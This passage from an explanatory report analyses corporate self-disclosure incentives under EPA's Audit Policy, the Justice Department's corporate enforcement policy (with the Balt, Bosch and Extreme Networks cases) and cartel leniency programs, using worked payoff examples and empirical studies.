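EPA's promise not to recommend prosecution is separate from the civil penalty reduction and does not require systematic discovery. The company must meet the other eight conditions, act in good faith and adopt a systematic approach to preventing further violations. A company that does this also qualifies for the 75% or 100% penalty reduction.

The promise does not cover a company whose senior managers took part in the violation or deliberately ignored it, or one with a widespread practice of concealing or condoning violations. If headquarters had told its plants to keep quiet about several leaks, including the factory's, reporting that leak would not stop EPA from recommending charges. The promise also does not protect culpable employees or subsidiaries that committed crimes.

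Companies report potential crimes outside the eDisclosure portal, and EPA requires more of them than of companies that use it. They must give investigators every requested document, the part of the audit report that revealed the violation, and access to all their employees and the people who did the audit. At the end of the investigation, a Voluntary Disclosure Board reviews the case. EPA created the Board in 1997 to keep these decisions consistent. The Board advises the head of EPA's criminal enforcement office, who makes a recommendation to the prosecutors. The prosecutors can reject it, so the company has to hand over its evidence before it knows whether they will charge it.

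### New owners and small businesses

In 2008 EPA created a version of the policy for companies that buy a facility with existing violations. It offers new owners larger penalty reductions than the ordinary policy does and relaxes some of the conditions. A buyer often reviews the facility's operations anyway, and it did not choose the previous owner's practices, so waiving a penalty is less likely to reward carelessness.

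The most important change is that a new owner can earn credit for violations that legally required monitoring would have revealed, if it discloses them before that monitoring first falls due. It can also sign an audit agreement with EPA before that date to set a timetable for auditing and disclosing. The 21-day disclosure period never starts before the purchase, and the previous owner's violations do not count as repeats. EPA staff handle these disclosures individually, so a buyer that files through the automated portal loses the special terms.

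The small-business policy eliminates or significantly reduces penalties for companies that voluntarily discover violations, promptly disclose them and correct them. Apart from the automatic extension, its main practical advantage is that a small firm can take up to 360 days to correct a violation, but only if it needs more than 180 days to install pollution prevention measures.

### State privilege and immunity laws

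Some states have gone further than EPA by passing audit privilege or immunity laws. A privilege law prevents the government, and often private plaintiffs, from obtaining an audit report or using it as evidence. An immunity law prevents the state from penalizing a company for violations it discloses.

An audit creates documents that can later be used to convict the company that paid for it. Pfaff and Sanchirico modeled this problem, and the case for an audit privilege starts from it. EPA partly addresses the problem by promising not to request or use an audit report to start an investigation. But the agency can demand the report if it has independent reason to suspect a violation, and its promise does not stop neighbors from seeking the report in a lawsuit. Law firms still warn clients that audits create documents opponents can obtain, and ArentFox Schiff's *How EPA’s Audit Policy Can Benefit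 Compliance Focused Businesses* lists this among the risks of regular auditing.

States can also offer more certainty by passing a statute. The Audit Policy is only guidance, which EPA may depart from in a particular case or revise without public notice. Some companies therefore asked EPA to turn it into a regulation. EPA declined, saying that the policy worked well and that guidance is easier to amend.

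EPA opposes both audit privilege and audit immunity laws. It argues that a privilege hides evidence of even the most serious violations from state investigators. A privilege would also keep people harmed by a leak from seeing an audit report that may explain why the leak happened, how far the contamination spread and what would prevent another one. EPA argues that immunity keeps states from imposing penalties that match the seriousness of a violation, as federal law requires of states that run federal environmental programs. The agency says that by 2000 federal courts had unanimously refused to recognize a privilege for environmental audits in government investigations.

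An audit privilege makes it safer for a company to look for violations, while EPA's penalty discounts reward it for reporting what it finds. A company with a privileged audit and no duty to report could discover a leak and tell nobody. Immunity does reward disclosure, but if the state also declines to recover what the company saved by complying late, the company can profit from the delay.

EPA generally defers to a state's penalty reductions if the state's policy meets the minimum requirements for running a federal program. But it reserves the right to bring its own case if a violation threatens health or the environment, involves a crime, repeats earlier violations or gives the company an advantage over competitors that obey the law. The factory could therefore receive immunity from its state and still face the $250,000 federal penalty.

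### Disclosures that nobody screened

EPA promises to screen Category 2 disclosures for criminal conduct and imminent hazards. *Additional Internal Controls Would Improve the EPA's System for Electronic Disclosure* (2022), a report by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, concluded that EPA could not ensure it was catching such cases.

Half of EPA's ten regional offices did not screen Category 2 disclosures, according to *Where Have All My Disclosed Violations Gone?*, the law firm Thompson Hine's account of the findings. The office responsible for much of the Midwest had nobody assigned to the task and no access to the portal. If the coatings factory were in that region, it could have reported a dangerous leak, received its automatic letter and reasonably assumed that someone at EPA had read the report, even though nobody in the regional office was assigned to screen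 it.

Screening fell short because EPA had no written national guidance on it and had given its staff no specific training. TSCAblog's *EPA OIG Finds Additional Internal Controls Would Improve EPA’s System* reports that some regions thought headquarters was responsible, while others lacked access or resources. EPA also had no performance measures for the portal and did not track its data systematically. The Inspector General warned of a risk that serious cases were going unaddressed, but did not prove that EPA had missed particular crimes. Without screening the disclosures, EPA could not tell how many it had missed.

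The Inspector General recommended national screening guidance, training, performance measures with a plan for monitoring them, and a review of the portal's functions. EPA agreed to all four. According to Thompson Hine, it promised the training by September 30, 2022 and the rest by September 30, 2023. On its public eDisclosure page, last updated in December 2024, EPA still promised to screen Category 2 disclosures but did not describe the procedure or give any results.

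### The 2025 "Compliance First" memorandum

*Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities* (Pritzlaff, 2025) instructs EPA's civil enforcement staff to seek compliance by the quickest and cheapest route. Craig Pritzlaff, then acting head of the agency's enforcement office, issued the memorandum on December 5, and it took effect immediately, including for open cases. It directs staff to promote self-reporting and voluntary audits, which it calls "find and fix," and to offer companies more help and training.

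Most of the specific changes affect companies that EPA has already caught. Staff must base each finding of a violation on the "best reading" of the law and refer ambiguous questions upward for a national decision. They need approval from the head of the enforcement office before proposing third-party audits or other remedies that go beyond clear legal requirements. Until EPA issues new guidance, settlements may not include supplemental environmental projects, which are environmentally beneficial projects that violators agree to carry out. Pritzlaff also rescinded a 2021 memorandum that encouraged several of these remedies.

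The memorandum does not name the Audit Policy, and it leaves the policy's nine conditions, deadlines and two discounts unchanged. ArentFox Schiff's claim that the new framework emphasizes the policy's continued importance is the firm's own interpretation. The memorandum does not cover the criminal program. Staff can still go straight to formal enforcement in emergencies that cause significant harm and against knowing, repeated violations.

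Even so, the memorandum could change the value of disclosing. Fish and Walkley (2026), in *EPA Memorandum*, expect EPA to rely more on informal settlements and orders without penalties, although they think the loss of supplemental projects could raise penalties in some cases. They leave open whether the memorandum changes EPA's practice or merely restates it. Fewer penalties would weaken the main financial reason for self-reporting, even as EPA promotes it. For example, if only half of the companies that EPA caught had to pay the $250,000 penalty, the average cost of being caught would fall to $125,000. Disclosure would then save money for a company that met all nine conditions only if its chance of being caught were above 40%, instead of 20%.

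State enforcement may fill part of the gap, since the memorandum directs EPA to defer more to the states. ArentFox Schiff advises companies to keep auditing, partly because they can often combine a federal disclosure with a similar state program to reduce the risk of a state penalty. But Fish and Walkley note that state agencies are short of resources too. A company that stays silent because it expects lenient treatment also assumes that the leniency will last, yet Pritzlaff's memorandum replaced guidance less than five years old.

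## The Justice Department's credit for disclosure and cooperation

If the coatings factory's leak turns out to be a crime, the company must report it to one of the Justice Department's own criminal offices to earn self-disclosure credit under the department's March 2026 policy. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a report to a regulator such as EPA generally does not qualify as self-disclosure, but prosecutors may count it as cooperation or remediation. The policy covers environmental crimes because it replaced the one the department's environmental prosecutors had used, as Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains.

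### A declination, a near miss or neither

The department commits to not prosecuting a company that voluntarily disclosed its misconduct, cooperated fully, and remedied the problem in good time, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. The company pays no fine, but it must give up its profits from the misconduct and compensate any victims.

Some companies cooperate fully and fix the problem but do not receive a declination, either because their good-faith report did not meet the policy's definition of self-disclosure or because aggravating circumstances warrant a criminal resolution. They receive a non-prosecution agreement, unless the aggravating circumstances are multiple or particularly egregious. The agreement should last less than three years and require no monitor. The fine is 50% to 75% below the low end of the sentencing guidelines range.

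In all other cases, including those where the company never reported anything, prosecutors choose the form of the outcome, its length and the fine. They can reduce the fine by at most 50%. Jones Day's *DOJ Announces New Corporate Enforcement Policy With Broader Reach* (2026) adds that the reduction presumably comes off the low end of the fine range if the company cooperated fully and remediated.

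Suppose a company made $8 million from bribery, and the low end of its fine range is $20 million. Its possible costs are:

| Outcome | Fine | Profits given up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declination | none | $8 million | $8 million |
| Near miss | $5 million to $10 million | $8 million | $13 million to $18 million |
| Any other case | at least $10 million | $8 million | at least $18 million |

A company whose disclosure is a near miss pays $18 million after a 50% reduction, the same as the best result for a company that never came forward. Disclosure may then change only the form of the outcome. A near miss normally brings a non-prosecution agreement without a monitor. A company that never came forward might have to plead guilty, although prosecutors are free to offer it the same agreement.

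The comparison uses the same $20 million starting point for both companies, which is reasonable if the report was late, because the guidelines give a late reporter no more points than a company that only cooperated. A company that reported in time but had aggravating circumstances would start from a lower range, so reporting would still save it money.

Credit for cooperation also reduces what a company can expect to pay if it stays silent. A company that is caught and then cooperates may owe only $18 million. Reporting costs $8 million when a declination is certain, so it saves money only if the chance of being caught is above 44%. For a near miss with a 75% reduction, the threshold is 72%. With a 50% reduction, reporting never saves money. If prosecutors gave no discount to companies they caught, those companies would owe $28 million and the thresholds would fall to 29%, 46% and 64%, but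 the companies would have less reason to help with the investigation.

These figures leave out collateral costs and the value of avoiding a conviction. For a company that could lose government contracts, a conviction may matter more than the fine.

### What a company has to do

Bracewell's *Horseshoes, Hand Grenades, and Voluntary Self-Disclosure* sets out several conditions that a self-disclosure must meet. The company must report in good faith to the appropriate office, about misconduct that the department does not already know of and that the company had no earlier obligation to disclose to it. As in the sentencing guidelines, the report must be reasonably prompt and come before exposure or an investigation is imminent. The company has to prove that it was prompt enough.

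EPA gives companies 21 days to report, but the Justice Department's general standard has no fixed deadline. The department encourages companies to report as early as possible, even before they finish an internal investigation.

The condition about earlier obligations has become easier to meet. The 2023 version disqualified a company that had any prior duty to disclose the misconduct. Since May 2025, only a prior duty to disclose it to the Justice Department disqualifies a company. Under that wording, the factory could qualify even if environmental law required it to report the leak to another agency.

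When an employee reports misconduct both to the company and to the department, the company can still qualify for a declination if it reports as soon as reasonably practicable and no later than 120 days after receiving the internal report. Without this exception, the employee's report would normally end the company's chance of a declination, because the department would already know. If a maintenance worker tells the factory about a crime on March 1 and the department on March 10, the factory has until June 29 at the latest. If its lawyers had enough information to report in April, the factory could lose the declination by waiting until the end of June. EPA's policy has no similar grace period.

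For full cooperation, the company must hand over all relevant facts that are not legally privileged, including everything it knows about the individuals involved, however senior they are. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, in its May 2025 version, contains definitions that the 2026 policy largely kept. The company has to:

- trace each fact to its source instead of offering a general account
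- volunteer information that prosecutors have not asked for
- preserve documents, including those held abroad, and translate them on request
- make current employees, and where possible former ones, available for interviews
- postpone its own interviews for a limited time if they would interfere with the government's investigation.

A company starts with no cooperation credit and earns it step by step, without having to give up attorney-client privilege. The 2026 policy also directs prosecutors to consider a company's size, sophistication and financial condition, so a small manufacturer need not search its documents as extensively as a multinational would.

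Remediation means finding out why the misconduct happened and fixing the causes. The company must have an effective compliance program and discipline the people responsible, including supervisors who failed to oversee them. It must also keep its business records, which includes controlling employees' use of messaging apps that delete messages automatically.

Aggravating circumstances concern how serious the offense was, how egregious or widespread the misconduct was, how much harm it caused, and the company's record. Under the 2026 policy, any criminal conviction or settlement counts against a company if it came in the past five years or involved similar misconduct. Prosecutors can still decline to charge the company after weighing these circumstances against its disclosure, cooperation and remediation.

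### From a presumption to a commitment

The Fraud Section intended its 2016 pilot program to guide companies deciding whether to disclose, according to Covington's *DOJ’s Criminal Division Sweetens the Pot for Companies* (2023). In 2017 the section turned the pilot into a formal policy for foreign bribery cases, and the rest of the Criminal Division later used that policy as informal guidance. The January 2023 revision applied to all of the division's corporate cases.

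Before that revision, there was a presumption that prosecutors would decline to charge a company that met the conditions, unless there were aggravating factors. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, the 2023 version let prosecutors decline a case with aggravating factors, but only if the company had reported immediately, had an effective compliance program and cooperated to an extraordinary degree.

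In May 2025 the division replaced the presumption with a statement that it "will decline" to prosecute companies that qualify. It also created the near-miss track:

| Version | Timely report, no aggravating circumstances | Late report in good faith, full cooperation | No report, full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Presumption of a declination | At most 50% off, with some weight given to the report | At most 50% off |
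| May 2025 | Declination | Non-prosecution agreement, 75% off | At most 50% off |
| March 2026 | Declination | Non-prosecution agreement, 50% to 75% off | At most 50% off |

In a case that ended in 2023, before the near-miss track existed, a company found that its sales agents and a subsidiary's employees had bribed officials in Vietnam, Indonesia and India, and took about 16 months to report it. Prosecutors judged this too slow but gave the company 45% off its fine, according to JD Supra's *Better Late Than Never*. Today it would get at least 50% off if prosecutors accepted that the report was in good faith and found no especially serious aggravating circumstances.

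The aggravating factors also changed. The 2023 list, which also appears in a November 2024 update of the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, included executive management's involvement in the misconduct. The 2025 and 2026 lists omit this factor. Prosecutors could still treat an executive's role as evidence that the misconduct was egregious, but it no longer counts against a company automatically.

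Outside the Criminal Division, the offers varied. In 2022 Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco ordered every office that prosecuted corporate crime to write its own policy, according to Venable. The National Security Division presumed a non-prosecution agreement even for companies that met all its requirements, as Paul Hastings' *DOJ’s National Security Division Issues Its First Corporate Declination* explains. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan offered more certainty in some financial cases, with a conditional declination letter within two to three weeks of a report.

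The 2026 policy offers the same terms in every office. But it replaces the fixed 75% near-miss discount with a range, and the Manhattan office's quick letter with an instruction to tell companies "as soon as practicable" whether they qualify. Prosecutors still judge whether a report was prompt, whether cooperation was full, and whether the misconduct was serious enough to rule out a declination.

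### Balt, Bosch and Extreme Networks

Three cases from 2026 show how prosecutors made these judgments:

| | Balt | Bosch | Extreme Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | March 19 | June 17 | October 27 |
| Conduct | Alleged bribes to a hospital physician in France | Unlicensed exports to Huawei | Unlicensed sales to a Russian weapons manufacturer |
| Outcome | Declination | Declination | Non-prosecution agreement |
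| Criminal fine | none | none | $487,860.92 |
| Disgorgement or forfeiture | about $1.2 million | $11,430,098 | $487,860.92 |
| Parallel case | Settlement in France | $36,184,680 fine from the Commerce Department | $1,529,685 penalty from the Treasury |

According to the declination letter described in Willkie's *DOJ declines to prosecute medical device company Balt for FCPA violations* (2026), Balt, a French medical device company, paid about $602,000 in bribes to a senior physician at a state-owned hospital, allegedly to get the hospital to buy its devices. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Resolves Foreign Bribery Investigation with Balt SAS* explains that prosecutors declined the case mainly because Balt reported the scheme while its internal investigation was still going on, identified the people involved, disciplined staff and ended the business relationships behind the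 payments. They also considered Balt's French settlement, which imposed compliance requirements.

The alleged scheme ran from about 2017 into 2023, and one of the two men charged was an executive at Balt's US subsidiary. Under the 2023 policy, prosecutors might have had to decide whether his role counted as involvement by executive management.

Bosch, the German engineering company, exported more than $70 million worth of sensors and software to Huawei between September 2020 and September 2024 without the required US license. The Department of Justice's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* cites prompt disclosure, full cooperation, and remediation that included discipline and more compliance staff as reasons for not prosecuting. Prosecutors found no aggravating circumstances, even though Bosch's compliance staff had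 been poorly equipped to interpret the export rule and the company had missed several warnings from outside firms.

Despite the declination, Bosch paid roughly $39.8 million in disgorgement and a Commerce Department fine, with about $7.8 million counted toward both. Prosecutors said the civil fine was adequate and gave that as a reason for not bringing charges, according to Clyde & Co's *DOJ National Security Division issues first declination under new Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). The case therefore doesn't show that they would have declined to charge Bosch if it had paid only disgorgement.

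Extreme Networks, a US maker of networking equipment, sold less than $500,000 of goods and services to a manufacturer of anti-aircraft missile systems. Employees at its Russian subsidiary hid the customer's identity from compliance staff. In April 2022 the company received a whistleblower's report and investigated with outside counsel. It reopened the investigation months later after new allegations. In October a journalist asked for comment and described facts that the company's lawyers had not known. Extreme Networks reported to the Justice Department days before the article appeared.

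Prosecutors decided that the report came too late because the company was about to be exposed, but they gave "significant weight" to its earlier efforts to investigate. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) lists other factors in the company's favor: only a small group of employees took part in the misconduct, and the company produced nearly 400,000 documents and closed the Russian subsidiary.

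The company received close to the minimum reward for a near miss. Ballard Spahr's *DOJ Announces First ‘Near Miss’ Non-Prosecution Agreement Under Its Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) puts the fine reduction at 50%, which prosecutors could also have given a company that reported nothing. A 75% reduction would have lowered the fine to about $244,000. The company avoided a monitor, but it had to admit to several crimes, and the agreement lasts three years although the policy calls for less than three.

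The Treasury judged the same report differently, treating the violations as voluntarily disclosed. It halved its base penalty even though it considered the violations egregious, according to National Law Review's *Sanctions Due Diligence Failures Lead to OFAC Settlement*. It also credited the criminal fine against its own penalty, so the company paid about $2 million in total.

Bosch's illegal sales were more than 140 times as large as those of Extreme Networks, yet only Extreme Networks had to admit to crimes and accept a non-prosecution agreement. Prosecutors gave timing as the reason. Extreme Networks employees had also deliberately hidden the Russian customer, while the department emphasized poor compliance advice in its account of Bosch, but prosecutors did not cite this difference as the reason for denying Extreme Networks a declination.

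None of the three cases shows that the 2026 policy led a company to report. Extreme Networks reported more than three years before the policy existed, and Balt received its declination letter a week after the policy took effect.

### How far a company can rely on the offer

Companies must decide whether to report before they know how prosecutors will classify the case. According to an analysis of the Balt declination, published on the legal site Mondaq, the line between a declination and a near miss can depend on who is judging. A company may need months of investigation to learn how widespread its misconduct was, but waiting that long can make its report late.

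In the $20 million example, a company certain of a declination should report if its chance of being caught is above 44%. If it instead sees a 30% chance of a near miss with a 50% reduction, its expected cost of reporting rises from $8 million to $11 million, and the threshold to 61%.

Gaskin, in *What Enforcement Record Says About Timely Disclosure*, reviewed nearly two dozen enforcement actions from the past decade and concluded that the credit the department presents as guaranteed may be uncertain. In several cases, a whistleblower, a press report or a parallel investigation had effectively ended the company's chance to report in time. A JD Supra analysis of the 2023 version of the policy suggested that a company with little information may do better to wait before reporting, unless the department is likely to hear of the matter from someone else.

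The 120-day rule creates similar pressure. Hogan Lovells' *It’s the final countdown... for self-disclosure under DOJ’s amended Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2024) warned that the deadline leaves little time to assess complex allegations such as foreign bribery and could lead to costly disclosures. A company might report a suspicion that proves unfounded and still have to pay for the inquiry.

The department has tried to reduce the uncertainty. Prosecutors must try to determine early whether a company qualifies, and must explain in a settlement why it received the amount of cooperation credit it did. As these explanations accumulate, lawyers will have more cases to compare. Balt and Bosch also show that companies can qualify before their investigations are finished. Under the near-miss track, a company that reports late but cooperates and remediates can normally still expect a non-prosecution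 agreement. But even an early answer about eligibility comes after the company has reported and can't take its disclosure back.

### Whether companies can buy their way out

Under a declination, a company gives up its profits but pays no fine, so a company that expected to discover and report only some of its violations could keep the profits from the rest. Arlen and Kraakman's objection to full waivers also applies to declinations, especially for crimes whose harm far exceeds their profits.

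The department replies that disclosure brings it cases and evidence sooner, and that it can still prosecute when the circumstances are serious enough. Its earlier policy also distinguished ordinary decisions not to charge from declinations under the policy, which were reserved for cases it would otherwise have prosecuted or settled criminally. A company that pays disgorgement in such a case may be paying for misconduct that nobody would have found. That argument is stronger for a hidden bribe than for a crime that a journalist or whistleblower was about to expose. Civil penalties can also make up for the missing criminal fine, as they did for Bosch, but only if a regulator has the power to impose them and is willing to use it.

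Critics also question how strongly the department will pursue companies that do not report. Appel (2026), in the trade publication Compliance Week, sees the policy as part of the Trump administration's general move away from prosecuting white-collar crime. Enforcement did fall sharply in foreign bribery cases. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* counts seven Justice Department actions in 2025, only two of them against companies, and one declination with disgorgement. That was the lowest level of public enforcement since the firm began tracking it in 2010.

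Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* counts 74 corporate resolutions in 2025, including declinations, and finds no dramatic change from earlier years, although companies paid less in total. Investigations take years, so many of those cases began under the previous administration, and the count may not reflect current enforcement. If companies believe that the department is opening fewer cases, a generous offer may attract fewer reports than a less generous one did when they expected to be caught.

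### Companies that report their employees

The policy protects only the company, which must name the people responsible to receive full credit. The company's interests can therefore conflict with theirs as soon as it begins to investigate. An employee may lose a job, face charges and have little control over the evidence the employer provides. Managers may also emphasize a subordinate's role and leave out their own.

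The Universities Space Research Association reported that its employee Jonathan Soong had arranged illegal exports and faked evidence that he had checked the buyer. Soong received a 20-month prison sentence in 2023. In April 2025, the department announced that it would not charge the association, citing its timely disclosure and extraordinary cooperation (*In re Universities Space Research Association*). Soong had used an intermediary to hide the sale from others, so punishing him but not the association seems easier to defend than it would be if managers had encouraged the crime.

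The Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, its 2023 policy for local federal prosecutors, defends the credit on the ground that disclosure lets the department reach wrongdoers sooner. The requirement to identify everyone involved, regardless of seniority, also guards against scapegoating, because a company that conceals an executive's role has not cooperated fully. But prosecutors can enforce the requirement only if they learn what the company left out.

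The 2026 cases partly support the department's argument. The department announced charges against two men alongside the Balt declination, but none alongside the Bosch declination. Both men are presumed innocent unless convicted. Nobody can say how much time disclosure saved without knowing when prosecutors would have discovered these cases on their own.

Punishing individuals can also preserve deterrence when the company escapes a fine. A sales director who expects the company to report a bribe has a strong reason not to pay it. But once the director has paid the bribe, the same threat is a reason to hide it.

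To encourage such employees to come forward, the Criminal Division started a pilot program for individuals who disclose their own part in a crime. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Division's Voluntary Self-Disclosures Pilot Program* describes it as reinforcing the corporate policy. If the director reports first, the company may lose its declination because the department already knows about the bribe. The 120-day exception would help the company only if the director had also reported the bribe internally.

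## Leniency for the first cartel member to confess

A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly agree on prices, rig bids or divide up customers. Each member holds evidence that could convict the others, so each has to worry that another will report first. A company that broke a rule alone, such as the coatings factory or an AI developer that skipped one of its own safety tests, only has to compare what it would lose by reporting with what it would lose on average by staying silent. For a cartel member, the loss from staying silent also depends on whether its rivals report.

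Competition authorities take advantage of this by giving full immunity only to the first member that confesses. Suppose two paint makers have fixed prices. A convicted company pays a fine of $10 million, and the authority has a 20% chance of finding the cartel without help. If the cartel comes to light in any way, each company also pays its customers $3 million in damages. The first to confess escapes the fine but not the damages. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of arriving first. One company's average cost is then:

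| | Its rival stays silent | Its rival confesses |
|---|---|---|
| It stays silent | $2.6 million | $13 million |
| It confesses | $3 million | $8 million |

The two companies together do best if both stay silent, which costs them $5.2 million in total, compared with $16 million if either or both confess. A company that fully trusts its rival stays silent, because confessing would cost it $400,000 more. A lone violator with the same costs would never report, even if the authority waived the whole fine.

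A little distrust is enough to change the decision. If the chance that the rival confesses is *p*, silence costs an average of 2.6 + 10.4*p* million dollars and confession costs 3 + 5*p*, so confessing is cheaper once *p* exceeds about 7%. The rival faces the same choice, so each company also has to consider how worried the other is about a confession. Larger cartels are more fragile because more companies could confess. With four rivals, each 2% likely to confess, the chance that at least one does is already close to 8%.

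The race to confess depends on denying immunity to the company that comes second. If both could get immunity, each could safely wait for the other to confess first.

Leniency may deter companies from forming a cartel if they expect a member to confess. But it can also help a cartel, because members can threaten to confess if one of them undercuts the agreed price. It also lowers the penalty for the first member to confess. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) describes the theoretical literature as ambiguous about leniency's effects for reasons like these.

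### The US rules

The Justice Department adopted its first cartel leniency program in 1978 and reformed it in 1993 (Polo and Motta, 2005, *Leniency Programs*). Under the 1978 version, prosecutors could refuse leniency, so a company had to confess without knowing whether it would receive immunity. The 1993 *Corporate Leniency Policy* promised not to charge a company that reported before an investigation began and met six conditions. It also made leniency available to some companies that reported after an investigation had begun, and extended protection to employees.

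The current rules, in the *Criminal Enforcement* chapter of the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, keep two routes to leniency. Type A is for a company that reports before the Antitrust Division has begun an investigation or heard of the cartel from anyone else. Type B is for a company that does not qualify for Type A but reports before the division has evidence likely to convict it. A Type B applicant must also be the first to qualify, and the division must decide that leniency would not be unfair to others.

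On both routes, the company itself must confess candidly, cooperate, and make its best efforts to compensate victims and improve its compliance program. It must not have coerced others into the cartel or clearly led or originated it. Otherwise, a company could organize a cartel, collect the profits and then turn in the members it had recruited.

Type A leniency also protects current directors, officers and employees who cooperate. This removes much of the conflict between a company and its managers that arises under the EPA and general Justice Department policies. Executives who fixed prices may face prison, so they have a personal reason to want their company to confess first. Under Type B, the division decides whether to protect them. An individual can also apply alone, and if an employee does so before the company applies, the company can no longer get Type A leniency.

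A company that has just found signs of a cartel can reserve its place in line for leniency with a marker. To get one, it must identify itself and the industry, and tell the division that it has found some evidence of an antitrust crime. Nobody else can get a marker for the same conspiracy while the company investigates. Without markers, a company would have to choose between checking the facts and applying first. The division later issues a conditional leniency letter, but normally sends the final one only after the investigation and any prosecutions have ended.

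In April 2022 the Antitrust Division began requiring leniency applicants to report promptly after discovering the cartel, according to the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers*. The 1993 policy had required them only to stop participating promptly, as JD Supra explains, so a company could quit the cartel and wait to see whether anyone else confessed. The new rule makes waiting riskier, but it gives a company that has already waited too long less reason to come forward. The division has no separate track for companies that narrowly miss the leniency conditions, and a company that reports but fails them is not eligible for a declination.

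Leniency does not cancel private lawsuits, and US law lets cartel victims collect three times their losses. But a 2004 statute limits a successful leniency applicant's liability to the actual losses, according to *The future of leniency programmes*, a background paper written for the OECD (Lapenta, 2023).

The limit makes a large difference in the two-company example. Suppose the $3 million is the customers' actual loss, so each company would ordinarily owe $9 million. Without the statute, confessing is cheaper only if the chance of the rival confessing is above 51%. With it, confessing first costs $3 million, while silence costs $3.8 million even if the rival never talks. A company then does better by confessing however much it trusts its rival. (The example assumes that each member pays only for its own sales, although US victims can often collect the whole cartel's damages from one member.)

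### The EU version

The European Commission, which can fine companies but cannot send anyone to prison, introduced its leniency program in 1996. A 2002 revision made full immunity more certain for the first company to come forward. Later applicants can receive smaller reductions in their fines, which brings the Commission more evidence but weakens the incentive to confess first.

In a 2025 case about a car battery cartel, the successful immunity applicant avoided a reported fine of $1.13 billion, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. EU law also limits an immunity applicant's private liability. The applicant pays for harm to its own direct and indirect purchasers, and compensates other victims only if the rest of the cartel cannot pay them in full. Courts may not order anyone to hand over the applicant's leniency statement.

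### Inferring how many cartels stay hidden

A fall in the number of cartels discovered could mean that there are fewer cartels or that they are better hidden. To tell which, researchers need a model of how cartels form, collapse and are discovered.

Miller built such a model and tested it on all the indictments and similar formal charges in US cartel cases from 1985 to 2005. If the 1993 reform improved detection, discoveries should jump at once, because the authority would be finding cartels that formed under the old rules. If the reform also discouraged new cartels, discoveries should later fall as fewer cartels remain to be found.

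According to Lapenta, discoveries followed this pattern, rising immediately after the reform and then quickly falling back to their earlier level. The rise remained after Miller controlled for the division's budget, the fines it imposed and the tendency of its caseload to move against the business cycle. He concluded that the evidence was consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence.

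A simplified example shows why a return to the old number of discoveries can be a sign of deterrence. Suppose 100 cartels are active. Each year the authority finds 10% of them, another 10% break up on their own, and 20 new ones form. Leniency then doubles the discovery rate to 20%, so the authority finds 20 cartels in the first year. If 20 new cartels still form annually, the number of active cartels eventually settles at about 67, and the authority finds about 13 a year. If discoveries instead settle at 10 a year, only 50 cartels are active and 15 new ones form annually, down from 20.

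That inference holds only if the discovery rate stays at 20%. If leniency exposed a backlog of old cartels and the rate then fell back to 10%, the authority would again find 10 a year, but 100 cartels would be active and the program would have deterred nobody. The number of discoveries alone cannot rule this out. Miller's inference also depends on discovered cartels resembling hidden ones. And because Miller compares one country with its own past, another lasting change around 1993 could have produced a similar pattern.

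European studies give some reason to take the backlog explanation seriously. Stephan (2009), in *An Empirical Assessment of the European Leniency Notice*, found that the EU's 1996 program largely failed to persuade members of active cartels to report. Immunity and discounts went mainly to members of cartels that were failing or had already failed. Most cases followed or coincided with equivalent US investigations, so the American authorities may deserve much of the credit. Nearly half of the leniency cases involved closely related violations in the chemicals industry, so the total overstates the number of separate successes.

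*An empirical study of the European corporate leniency program* (Brenner, 2009) also examined the 1996 program, using data from 1990 to 2003. It found evidence that leniency left the Commission better informed about the cartels it pursued and shortened investigations by about a year and a half. It did not find that leniency made collusion harder. The program could therefore save investigators time without reducing the number of cartels, although the data end too soon to judge the 2002 revision.

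The timing of applications also raises doubts about how often companies race to confess. Gärtner and Zhou (2012), in *Is There Really a Race to the Enforcer's Door?*, examined 16 years of Commission decisions and found that companies often applied long after their cartel had collapsed. The payoff table above leaves out the profits from a working cartel, which give its members another reason to stay silent while it lasts. But a company that fears a rival's confession should not wait years after those profits have ended. Many companies may have trusted their former partners not to confess, or applied only when something else made discovery more likely.

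In *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, Zhou (2016) examined cartels that the European Commission prosecuted between 1996 and 2014. The start of an investigation did not change how quickly companies applied for leniency in the same market, but it increased applications in other markets where one of the companies under investigation was also colluding, probably because the other members of those cartels now had a partner under pressure. Zhou also found that the 2002 revision of the leniency program increased the rate of applications before an investigation began, which suggests that a more certain offer attracted companies that the 1996 program had not.

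### Fines, leniency and rewards in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can count every cartel, including those that no authority would have found. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (2009, final version 2012), Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues had volunteers act as competing sellers who could agree on prices, and varied the rules.

In an experiment, fines without leniency led to fewer cartels but higher prices in the cartels that did form. Participants were willing to report a cartel, and pay a fine themselves, to punish a partner who had undercut the agreed price, and this threat helped keep prices up. Adding leniency deterred more cartels, but those that survived were more stable. When the researchers paid participants for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level.

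Counting cartels would therefore miss part of leniency's effect on customers, who may pay more to the cartels that remain. The experiment can isolate the effect of each rule because the researchers controlled which rules applied. It is weaker evidence of how large the effects would be outside the laboratory, where executives risk prison and have legal advice, and a cartel may last for years.

### Fewer applications after 2015

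Leniency applications fell sharply in many countries after 2015 and have only partly recovered. The OECD's ten-year review, which Ferrari and Crofts (2025), in *Global antitrust enforcement on the wane, OECD head says*, covered in December 2025, gives the yearly changes. The levels below follow from those rounded percentages:

| Year | Change from the year before | Level (2015 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
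| 2016 | −17% | 83 |
| 2017 | −10% | 75 |
| 2018 | +5% | 78 |
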